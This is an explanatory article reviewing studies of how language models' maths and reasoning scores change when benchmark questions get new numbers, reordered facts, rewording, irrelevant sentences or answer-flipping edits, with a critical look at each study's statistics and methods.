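When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general decline when they analyzed the models together. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since written that their results are not significant under these assumptions, which they dispute.

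Two of those four differences are doubtful. The published results give identical averages to several pairs of related models, such as 25.6% for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, which suggests that somebody copied rows by mistake. The base version's score fell from 50% to 25.6% in those results, but only from 48.0% to 47.7% in the 2026 rerun. Llama 3 8B, which had apparently improved, also has the same average as a related model, and its score fell in the rerun. The other two models, Phi-2 and a small Mistral model, did worse on the new versions in the rerun too.

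### A model that separates new wording from larger numbers

The toy question suggests that larger numbers in the new versions could also explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions had larger numbers across the test as a whole. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged a modest increase, which they needed to generate enough versions, but considered it too small to matter.

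To separate the two explanations, Długosz and colleagues fitted the following statistical model to each language model's answers:

Correct ~ Variant + number load + (1 | template)

Whether an answer is correct depends on whether the question is a generated version, how large its numbers are, and which template it comes from. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Variant" is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original. The last term, for the template, gives each template its own starting difficulty, because 50 versions of a hard question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines effects that apply to every question with differences between templates.

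Number load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in figures, so each extra digit adds about one. The original toy question has a load of about 5.1:

log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 1.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.8.

The generated version in the table above has a load of 7.4. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 0.74. The 2.2 extra units in the toy question would therefore cut the odds roughly in half. On a template where the model would otherwise be right 90% of the time, its accuracy would fall to about 82%.

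The team first fitted the statistical model without number load. They then refitted it 2,000 times for each language model, each time on a random selection of templates, to judge which effects could be due to chance. Only 8 of the 20 language models showed a significant change between original and generated questions. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce one false alarm on average even if there are no real changes. After the team corrected for this, only the drop for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant.

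When the team added number load to the analysis, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers seem to explain much of Phi-3.5-mini's drop, but they explain little of Gemma 2B's. For Gemma 2B, the estimated effect of a question being generated hardly changed (it multiplied the odds by 0.42 before and 0.49 after), and the result lost significance mainly because it had already been close to the threshold.

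The other 12 models may also have done worse on the generated questions. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on them, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. These are far from 19 independent findings, because the models share the same 100 templates and many belong to the same families. But a test with only 100 original questions will often miss a drop of five points. Adding more templates would make such a drop easier to detect, while generating more versions of each template wouldn't help much.

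### Whether arithmetic counts as reasoning

Długosz and colleagues, like the critique by Ivanova and colleagues, hold that arithmetic errors should not count as reasoning errors. The two can be hard to separate. A small Mistral model given the generated toy question made an arithmetic error when it added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then made a reasoning error by subtracting the total, 238, from 158, which was only part of that total. It got −80 and declared that the problem contained an error.

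Controlling for number load can hide mistakes of this second kind. Larger numbers don't change how to solve the toy question, so a model that subtracts the wrong way round only when the numbers are large has a basic reasoning flaw. Długosz and colleagues cite Shrestha and colleagues (2025), who found that large numbers often damaged models' reasoning as well as their arithmetic.

A more direct check is to remove the arithmetic. In another experiment, the team asked models to write a short Python function, which a computer then ran. Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals this way and 66.6% on the generated versions, so its 20-point drop disappeared. It could apparently set up the new problems but not do the arithmetic. The check is less useful for a model that struggles with the format. When the team reworded the worked examples without asking for code, Llama 3 8B fell from 55% to 21% on the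 original questions and often returned nothing. The drop on generated questions was no longer significant, but with scores that low, that isn't evidence of sound reasoning.

All 20 models in the rerun have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is proprietary or recent. The number-load measure ignores fractions, decimals and the type of sum. The rerun also omits GSM-NoOp, a version of the test with irrelevant clauses, on which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found much larger drops in accuracy. The rerun weakens the claim that changing the numbers exposes a general failure of reasoning, but it has no bearing on the GSM-NoOp result.

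### Competition problems rewritten as code

Larger numbers caused even more trouble in an earlier test. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) rewrote problems from MATH, a benchmark of secondary-school competition problems, as computer programs. Each program has one function to choose the inputs, another to write the question and a third to compute the answer.

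For example, one problem asks for the probability that the two Es in a random arrangement of the letters of SIXTEEN are not next to each other. For a word of n letters with two Es, the answer is (n − 2)/n, or 5/7 here. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters that contains two Es. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

The team rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems, including all those that the models in the study could solve. They generated three new versions of each and gave a model credit only if it solved the original and all three. They defined the reasoning gap as the percentage of a model's original score that it lost under this rule. GPT-4 solved 1,299 original problems and kept credit for 541, a gap of 58%. The other models had gaps of up to 80%.

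GPT-4's gap was larger on the problems that changed. Of the 541 problems it still solved, 239 had no slots to vary, so their "new versions" were identical to the originals. Without those problems, the number GPT-4 solved fell from 1,060 to 302, a gap of 72%.

Requiring correct answers to the original problem and all three new versions penalizes ordinary unreliability. A model that solved each new version 75% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all three only 42% of the time and show a gap of 58%. Independent errors don't explain GPT-4's gap, which was already close to its final size with a single new version. For most of the problems it lost, GPT-4 must have failed the new versions together, either because it had never known the method or because the new versions were harder.

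At least some of the generated problems were much harder than the originals. One original problem has a spinner with four sections, labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another with five sections, labelled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. It asks for the probability that the product of the two results is an even two-digit number. A solver can list the 20 products and find 7 that qualify. The program for this problem can choose labels with up to five digits and ask about ten-digit products, so the solver may face 20 or more long multiplications. The team also used short prompts that did not ask the models to write out their working.

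The same program has a bug that can add extra numbers to the first spinner while the text still describes four sections. GPT-4 answered "no solution" to all three new versions, which the instructions told it to do if it did not know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its success on the original had been spurious. But "no solution" is a sensible reply if a question describes four sections and lists six labels.

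One clear benefit of rewriting problems as code was that the team had to solve each problem again. One equation had two solutions, −2 and 1, but the benchmark's answer key listed only 1, and some models had given that same wrong answer. After the team corrected the problem and changed its numbers, those models no longer matched the key. This is fairly good evidence of contamination, because a model is more likely to reproduce a mistake in the key if it has seen the key.

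### Matching a generator to its original

If a generator changes two features at once, you can't tell from the score which one mattered. The toy template was meant to vary the numbers but also made them larger. The spinner program made the arithmetic longer and sometimes contradicted the text. The SIXTEEN program replaced a familiar word with a string of letters that is harder to count. Generated questions have to match the original on everything except the feature under test.

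The simplest safeguard is to make sure the template can reproduce the original question. For the toy question, Ivanova and colleagues proposed 4 to 40 blocks, 1 to 20 animals, 1 to 20 rings, 4 to 40 balls and a total of 10 to 100. These ranges include all the original values, and a tube of 4 to 40 balls is also more believable than one of 85 to 200. Using their measurements of how well two models add, they estimated how often each would get all the sums in the question right. The smaller ranges raised the estimate from 82.1% to 86.6% for Phi-3.5-mini but only from 98.2% to 99.0% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the same mismatch can affect one model much more than another.

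Even when a template's range includes the original values, the generated questions can be harder than the originals if those values sit at the easy end. A tester should therefore also compare the whole set of generated questions with the originals, for example on the number of digits, how often a sum carries over to the next column, the number of steps and the length of the text. Small edits make it easier to match the originals' difficulty. Changing the toy question to 32 blocks, 7 animals, 9 rings and a total of 63 changes the answer to 15 and leaves the arithmetic about as hard as before.

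Checking the models' working directly can show how much a remaining mismatch matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the equations from Gemma2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On problems with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. The model's score fell by 7.9 points in the original study and by 3.4 in the rerun, so arithmetic errors could explain a quarter of the drop or most of it, depending on which measurement is right.

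Testers can also measure the effect of number size directly instead of letting it distort another comparison. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a benchmark with six levels of change to the numbers, which shows how performance depends on their scale.

### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

All the tests above keep the solution method the same, so a model could pass them by learning a fixed procedure for each type of question and applying it to whatever numbers appear. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stop using the procedure when it no longer applies.

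For MATH-Perturb, 12 doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, each in two ways. After a simple edit the original solution method still works, and after a hard edit it doesn't. Both edits change the text as little as possible but change the answer, so a model can't succeed by recalling the original answer.

In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, will give a presentation. What is the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. Changing ten people to twelve would be a simple edit. In the hard edit, the presenters have an order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which happens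 in a third of the cases where the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as requiring only three consecutive seats and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 runs, and this misreading accounted for 30% of its errors.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models from early 2025 and before. Simple edits did little to lower most models' scores. o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals and 95.0% after simple edits, while GPT-4o fell from 67.0% to 62.0%. The team found no gaps close to the 58% to 80% that Srivastava and colleagues had reported, and credited the difference to progress in newer models. Some of the difference must also come from the method, since the students checked each edit individually and the models wrote out their working.

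Hard edits lowered every model's score. o1-mini fell to 78.5% and GPT-4o to 39.4%. Misapplied methods explain only part of these drops, because many of the edited problems also require more advanced mathematics. To estimate how much each cause contributed, the researchers read 20 wrong answers from o1-mini to problems it had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of these errors to a memorised method. If that share is typical, memorised methods account for about half of o1-mini's drop, but 20 answers are too few for a precise figure.

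Another experiment held the difficulty constant and showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the edited one. As expected, this helped nearly all models after simple edits. After hard edits, large proprietary models solved many problems that they had previously failed but failed many that they had previously solved, and most models ended up with only a small net gain. The newly failed problems were unchanged and within the models' reach, so the example had evidently led the models to use the wrong method.

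The benchmark can also reveal contamination, because 164 of its problems come from the MATH training set and 115 from the test set. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 32% on the original training-set problems but only 7% after simple edits. On the test-set problems, it scored 5% before the edits and 8% after. The drop on the training-set problems is what memorisation would produce, and the low scores on the test-set problems show how little the model could do without it.

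### Results on models from 2026

GSM-Symbolic is largely too easy for current models. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran it with Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's leading model at the time), the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. Each model answered ten versions of each of the 100 templates. The post describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models, and concludes that these models handle elementary arithmetic robustly. The failures that Mirzadeh and colleagues found in small models from 2024 therefore don't show how well the best models now handle new names and numbers in school problems.

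Apple released the generated questions along with the templates, so newer models may have trained on them. New templates would be a safer check, as would newly written questions such as those in GSM1k, which follow the style of GSM8K.

The other reason is that even a near-perfect average can hide a repeatable failure. Only the results for each template would show whether a model's few errors are scattered across templates or come from failing all ten versions of the same problem.

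## The same problem reworded, reordered or given irrelevant details

New names and numbers change the sums a model has to do, which is why the dispute over GSM-Symbolic was so hard to settle. A tester can avoid that difficulty by keeping every number and changing only the presentation, for example by altering the layout, reordering the facts, rewording the problem without changing its meaning, or adding an irrelevant detail. The correct answer stays the same, so any difference in a model's answers must come from the presentation, chance or the scoring.

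### Layout, and how testers score the answers

A prompt for a reading test might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", or write the same labels in capitals or with different punctuation. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate such layouts by changing capitalization, punctuation, spacing and numbering style while keeping the words the same. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and measured the spread, a model's accuracy with its best layout minus its accuracy with its worst.

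The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The spread persisted with larger models, extra worked examples and training to follow instructions. Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in another.

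These models date from 2022 and 2023, and the way the team scored them matters too. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities a model assigned to the valid options and took the highest as its choice, rather than having it write an answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from this method and from rigidly matching written answers to a key. A program that looks for "(B)", for instance, will mark "the second option" wrong. The spreads were even larger when Sclar and colleagues matched written answers, which fits the argument.

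Hua and colleagues put six benchmarks to seven models, using twelve templates with different instructions and answer formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, probability scoring put Google's Gemma-2-9B anywhere from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The team then had the model write its answers and asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each one matched the key. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, around an average of 90%. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for these scores, but twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5, so 1.7 is probably what the team meant.)

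A model judge isn't essential, since on the MATH competition problems a program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, better scoring raised the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.15 to only 0.50. The correlation reached 0.90 when the team included three proprietary models, perhaps because those are easy to tell apart from the open ones.

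Individual answers also changed with the template. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 27% of the questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. On the other 73%, it was either right every time or wrong every time, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. Random word choice can't explain the changes, because the models always chose their most probable next word. The share of questions affected was 48% on GPQA, where Gemma-2 may often have been guessing. The 14% on ARC-Challenge is more informative, since the model's average score there hardly changed.

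### The order of the facts

If A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, then C is true, whichever of these facts comes first. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested whether order affects models' reasoning, using longer chains of rules about nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz". A program wrote each problem with its rules in the order a proof would use them, then generated versions with the rules in other orders. The models had to write out the whole proof, which counted as wrong if it included an invented fact or rule.

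The team described each order using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of rules that appear in proof order minus the share that appear the other way round. It is 1 for proof order and −1 for the exact reverse. At 0.5, three quarters of the pairs are in proof order. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs for problems with 12 rules, all of them needed.

| Model | Tau 1 | Tau 0.5 | Tau 0 | Tau −0.5 | Tau −1 |
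|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. GPT-4-turbo did worst when the rules were only slightly out of order, while PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order approached the reverse of the proof. The most common error was usually an invented fact. The models tended to use the rules in the order they read them, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they made up the facts it needed.

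Chen and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people also preferred proof order, but the order made no drastic difference to their success with simple if-then steps. The team didn't give people these problems, and most readers would probably want to take notes to trace 12 shuffled rules about nonsense words, so the comparison with people is only rough.

The team also reordered the sentences of 220 problems from GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, to make a test called R-GSM. In one of them, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills on the way home comes only after all this. He got home with 40 bills and kept 20 of them, worth $400, which tripled to $1,200, or 240 $5 bills. All four models had solved the original version but failed this one. The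 published response subtracts the 10 lost bills at the end and gives 290.

GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 94.1% to 85.0% on R-GSM, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's fell from 80.5% to 69.1%. The net drops again understate how many individual results changed. Gemini failed about 45 problems it had solved in their original order and solved about 20 it had failed in that order.

But the way the team chose the new orders exaggerates the effect. For each problem, a program tried one order after another until a model failed, and the researchers could use that order if it preserved the answer. The first four sentences of a five-sentence problem can be arranged in 23 other ways. A model that answers each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will fail at least one of the 23 in 69% of problems. R-GSM therefore shows that harmful orders exist, but not how much an ordinary reordering lowers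 accuracy. The logic problems are better evidence because the team chose the orders for those without looking at the models' answers.

### Matched wordings of the queue problem

Jiang and Zhai's queue questions are the most thorough test of equivalent wording. Their approach, which they call competence-based evaluation, requires a model to answer every equivalent version of each problem correctly.

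Their program puts a group of people in a random order, using nine group sizes that double from 4 to 1,024, and writes one fact about each neighbouring pair. It shuffles the facts and the list of names, then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Half of the correct answers are yes. To make the matched version, it rewrites some of the facts with "behind" in place of "in front of", swaps the names in those facts so they stay true, and shuffles everything again. Each model in the main study answered 200 matched pairs of problems at each size. It could reply only yes or no, without writing out any working.

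A pair can turn out in three ways. The model gets both versions right (R), both wrong (D), or exactly one right (U). These shares cover every case, and a pair with one right answer counts for half in the average, so

R + D + U = 1  and  mean accuracy = R + U/2.

The counts for GPT-5-mini, which follow from the published percentages and the numbers of changed answers, are below.

| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
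|---|---|---|
| Original right | 982 | 278 |
| Original wrong | 314 | 226 |

Across 1,800 pairs, R is 54.6%, D is 12.6% and U is 32.9%. The mean accuracy is 54.6 + 16.4 = 71.0%, which is also the average of the model's scores of 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the reworded versions. Those two scores alone are consistent with any R from 42% to 70%, and so with any U from 58% down to 2%. If the model's successes on the two versions had been unrelated, U would have been about 41%.

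U includes random slips as well as effects of wording, so Jiang and Zhai also sent each original prompt a second time unchanged. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to the identical prompt only 75.1% of the time. About a quarter of its answers therefore changed without any rewording, and rewording added only 8 percentage points. The effect of wording is much clearer for GPT-4.1, which contradicted itself on 3.6% of identical prompts and 12.1% of reworded ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect perfectly, since a model may also be less sure of its answer to the reworded version.

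Another experiment tested order and wording separately. Shuffling only the order of the facts left GPT-4.1's accuracy at 93.2%, against 93.1% on the originals, while rewording all of them in their original order lowered it to 84.1%. GPT-5 similarly scored 93.6% after shuffling and 82.4% after rewording. These results don't refute the earlier ones on premise order, because Chen and colleagues asked for a full proof, while these questions need only a one-word answer.

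Problem size also affected accuracy, and some models did worse with only a few more people. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the original problems dropped from 94.0% with four people to 75.5% with eight. GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly in 97.0% of pairs with four people and 56.8% of pairs with 1,024.

When the program wrote the same queues in terms of left and right, the ranking of the models changed. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.1% to 70.9% on the original versions, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 had answered yes to 78% of the questions, although half of the correct answers were no. A habit like this can raise invariance without any reasoning. If a model says yes with probability q regardless of the question, its answers to two versions will agree by luck with probability

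e = q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 66% when q is 0.78. Jiang and Zhai correct for this with (invariance − e) / (1 − e), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by luck. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B had an invariance of 57.3% on the front and behind questions, but its average corrected score was 0.00.

Training improved Qwen3.5-9B but did not make it reliable. The researchers rewarded it for correct answers to ordering questions that used other relations, and its accuracy on front and behind questions rose from 55.6% to 81.2%. It then gave the same answer to an identical prompt 93.7% of the time, up from 64.8%, but its invariance rose only to 73.3%. Testing the trained model by repeating the same question would therefore make it look much more reliable than it is.

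### More reasoning effort, and 2,048 names

Letting the model work through the problem removes most of these failures. The table gives results, as percentages, for GPT-5.4 at four reasoning effort settings.

| Effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 names | Reworded | Invariance | Original, 2,048 names | Reworded | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
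| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

With up to 1,024 names, invariance rose from 79.2% with no reasoning to 99.4% at high reasoning effort. At medium effort, the model's answers matched almost as often on reworded prompts (98.4%) as on identical ones (98.8%), so rewording had little effect. The main study's failures are therefore better evidence of how these models answer quickly than of what they can do when allowed to reason.

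The drop at 2,048 names is harder to interpret because the program that made the reworded versions also changed how it selected facts to rewrite. With up to 1,024 names, it rewrote a single block of facts at the back of the queue. With 2,048, it selected facts individually, so the rewritten ones were scattered throughout. The drop from 99.4% to 65.0% on reworded questions at high effort could come from the extra length, the scattering or both. The original versions contain no rewritten facts, so their smaller drop, from 99.9% to 94.0%, is better evidence of an effect of length.

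With up to 1,024 names, the block arrangement may also have made it easier to use the known shortcut of answering from the single fact about a person at one end of the queue. When the program rewrites the back of a long queue, the sentence about the last person almost always begins with their name and contains "behind", and the sentence about the first person almost always begins with their name and contains "in front of". A model could look up the name and read off the answer. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 82.6% on the block versions and 74.9% on versions with scattered changes, as expected if it used the shortcut. The near-perfect scores at high effort don't show that the model can follow a chain of a thousand steps.

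At 2,048 names, ranking the effort settings by invariance alone would be misleading. Low effort has the highest invariance, 82.5%, because the model was so often wrong on both versions. Mean accuracy at low effort is about 59% and U is 17.5%, so the identities above give an R of about 50% and a D of about 33%. At high effort, R is about 63% and D is only about 4%.

An invariance test can also miss a shortcut if the edit doesn't change the feature that the shortcut uses. An earlier version of the queue program listed the names in their correct order before giving the shuffled facts, so the list revealed the answer. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on such questions scored 100.0% on the originals and 99.9% on the reworded versions, with 99.9% invariance. Once the researchers shuffled the list of names, its scores fell to 62.3% and 66.1%. Comparing the original and reworded questions could not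 expose the shortcut because both had listed the names in the correct order.

### Adding a sentence that doesn't matter

Adding material to a problem is riskier than rearranging it, because a careless addition can change the right answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to each Wikipedia paragraph in a reading test. The average score of sixteen systems, based on word overlap with the reference answers, fell from 75% to 36%. People scored 91.2% on the original test. Those systems are now obsolete, but researchers have since used the same method to test language models.

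In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant details to school maths problems. To build their test set, GSM-IC, they chose 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, then made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. The added sentence could be on or off topic, name either a stranger or someone connected to a character, and contain a number either similar in size to those in the problem or very different. The researchers checked by hand that no addition affected the solution.

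In one item, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is 6 × $8 = $48. The added detail is that her neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one of the prompting methods, an OpenAI model from 2022 used the 10 months and answered $960. With another, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, an error that doesn't involve the added number.

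With prompts that included a worked example, that model, code-davinci-002, solved 95% of the base problems and 72.4% of the items with an added sentence. It solved every tested variant of only 6% of the problems. That figure is low partly because the test had 4,000 items, or about 40 for each problem. A model that was right 98% of the time with independent errors would get all 40 right on only 45% of the problems. The fall from 95% to 72.4% is easier to interpret, though it may include some failures that any edit would have caused. Testing a harmless rewording of the same 100 problems would have helped estimate how many.

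Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built artificial arithmetic problems from graphs of linked quantities to control the irrelevant material exactly. They found that this material affected both which steps the models took and how accurately they did the arithmetic, as the two wrong answers about Maria's soap suggest. Training on problems with strong distractions helped, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

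To make GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues took their GSM-Symbolic templates and added clauses that seem relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

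All the models did worse with the added clauses. The table compares the average percentage scores of some of the models from 2024 on GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

These drops are far bigger than those from new names and numbers, and larger numbers can't explain them. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed some models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. These examples should have made it clear what to calculate, but Llama 3 8B did no better with them.

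### Cats and reasoning models

Researchers next looked for a sentence that would mislead a model on almost any problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite maths problems until DeepSeek V3, a conventional model, got them wrong. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems. They then gave the 574 rewritten problems to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which failed 114. When people checked the problems R1 had failed, only 60% still had their original meaning, so R1's "errors" on the other 40% might have been correct answers to different questions.

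From the rest, the team extracted three additions that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question that suggested a wrong answer, such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tried each on 225 problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without an addition and 4.5% when a problem counted as an error if R1 got it wrong with any of the three. The widely repeated claim that such sentences triple R1's errors comes from these two figures.

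But three attempts give a model three chances to fail. If R1 had a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, with independent errors, it would fail at least one of three in 4.4% of cases. Testing each addition separately is fairer, and the three multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the team numbered them in the order of its published examples, the sentence about cats had no effect on R1 and raised the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 24%. The paper's abstract, however, says that this kind of addition more than doubles the chance of error.

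The suggested answer had the largest effect on R1, but it is a hint from the person asking, so a solver might reasonably take it into account, unlike the fact about cats' sleep. The paper's example of this addition also has a mistake. In the problem, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. Bob must weigh 160 pounds and Jim 40, since 160 − 120 = 40, which is a quarter of 160. The paper presents a change from 171.43 to 160 as a successful attack, but 160 is the right answer.

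The study has somewhat better evidence that the additions made models write longer responses. R1's response was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases, and o1's in 26%. Some of these increases would occur even if the models answered the same prompt twice.

Jiang and Zhai tested newer models by adding facts about unrelated people to their queue questions. GPT-5-mini's average barely changed, because 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went the other way. Again, many of these changes were slips, since 21% of its answers changed when it received an identical prompt. GPT-5's invariance between original and reworded questions fell from 92.9% to 89.8% when the program added as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones. Both models answered without reasoning, so these figures don't show how a current model would handle the kiwi problem if it could reason first.

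### Whether a reader would use the detail

People usually mention a detail because it matters, and school problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need. When a model uses an irrelevant number, the cause might therefore be a sensible guess about what the writer intended rather than a reasoning error.

This objection is strong for some GSM-NoOp items. In one, a buyer purchases ten sourdough loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer is going to give away three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-mini and o1-preview removed the donated items first and answered $39. Donating a loaf doesn't change what it cost, but the donation is worded as a condition of the question, so a reader could easily conclude that the comparison was meant to cover only the items left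 over.

Other items are less ambiguous. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the model must work out how much he should pay now. The problem also mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. The kiwi item is even clearer, because small kiwis still count toward Oliver's total.

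Misplaced trust in the writer explains some of the wrong answers, especially on GSM-NoOp, but probably not most of those on GSM-IC. If it were the whole explanation, telling the model that some details might not matter should solve the problem. When Shi and colleagues added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions," code-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, still far below its 95% on the base problems. The model also got only 80.7% right when the added sentence was off topic, for example about somebody's shoe size, which no reader would expect to affect the price of soap. On GSM-NoOp, eight worked examples whose solutions didn't use an irrelevant clause in the question didn't help Llama 3 8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with them.

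Human scores on the same items would help settle the matter, but none of the three maths studies (GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp and the one with the cats) reports them. Rajeev and colleagues state, without measuring it, that people ignore the added text when told to solve the problem, but Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information significantly lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults. So it is unsafe to assume that people would score close to 100% on GSM-NoOp, or that they would all ignore the donated loaves.

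To get a useful human baseline, testers could give each person only one version of each problem, with or without the extra clause, and ask those who saw the clause whether it affected their answer. If many careful readers subtract the donated loaves, the item is ambiguous and the tester should rewrite or drop it. If nearly everyone counts the small kiwis, a model that leaves them out has made a mistake that the wording doesn't explain.

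## Pairs of questions where one small change reverses the answer

A model can answer consistently while ignoring the fact that determines the right answer. For example, a model that recommends walking to any nearby place will recommend walking to a car wash to get a car washed, however the question is worded, even though the car has to be there. To catch this flaw, a tester must change the decisive fact and check that the answer changes too.

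### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed that benchmark builders routinely make these small changes to their test questions. People who write test questions fall into habits, which appear in both the training data and the test. In one well-known set of sentence pairs, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears when the first sentence implies the second. A model can learn to answer no whenever it sees "cat" and score well on those pairs.

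They propose that the benchmark's own writers take test items and make small edits that usually change the correct answer. If a true caption says that two dogs are face to face, changing "two" to "three" makes it false. The edit keeps nearly all the original wording, so a rule based on the writers' habits will usually give the same answer as before, which is now wrong. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right.

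The team wrote contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested a leading model of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten. The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic. Some of the DROP edits added a reasoning step, which could have made the questions harder, but the model did better on those (67.5) than on edits that changed the order of events (47.3). Team members also answered samples from four benchmarks, using edits that colleagues had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' fell by 4.6 to 15.2 on the same benchmarks. Greater difficulty therefore explains only part of the models' drops.

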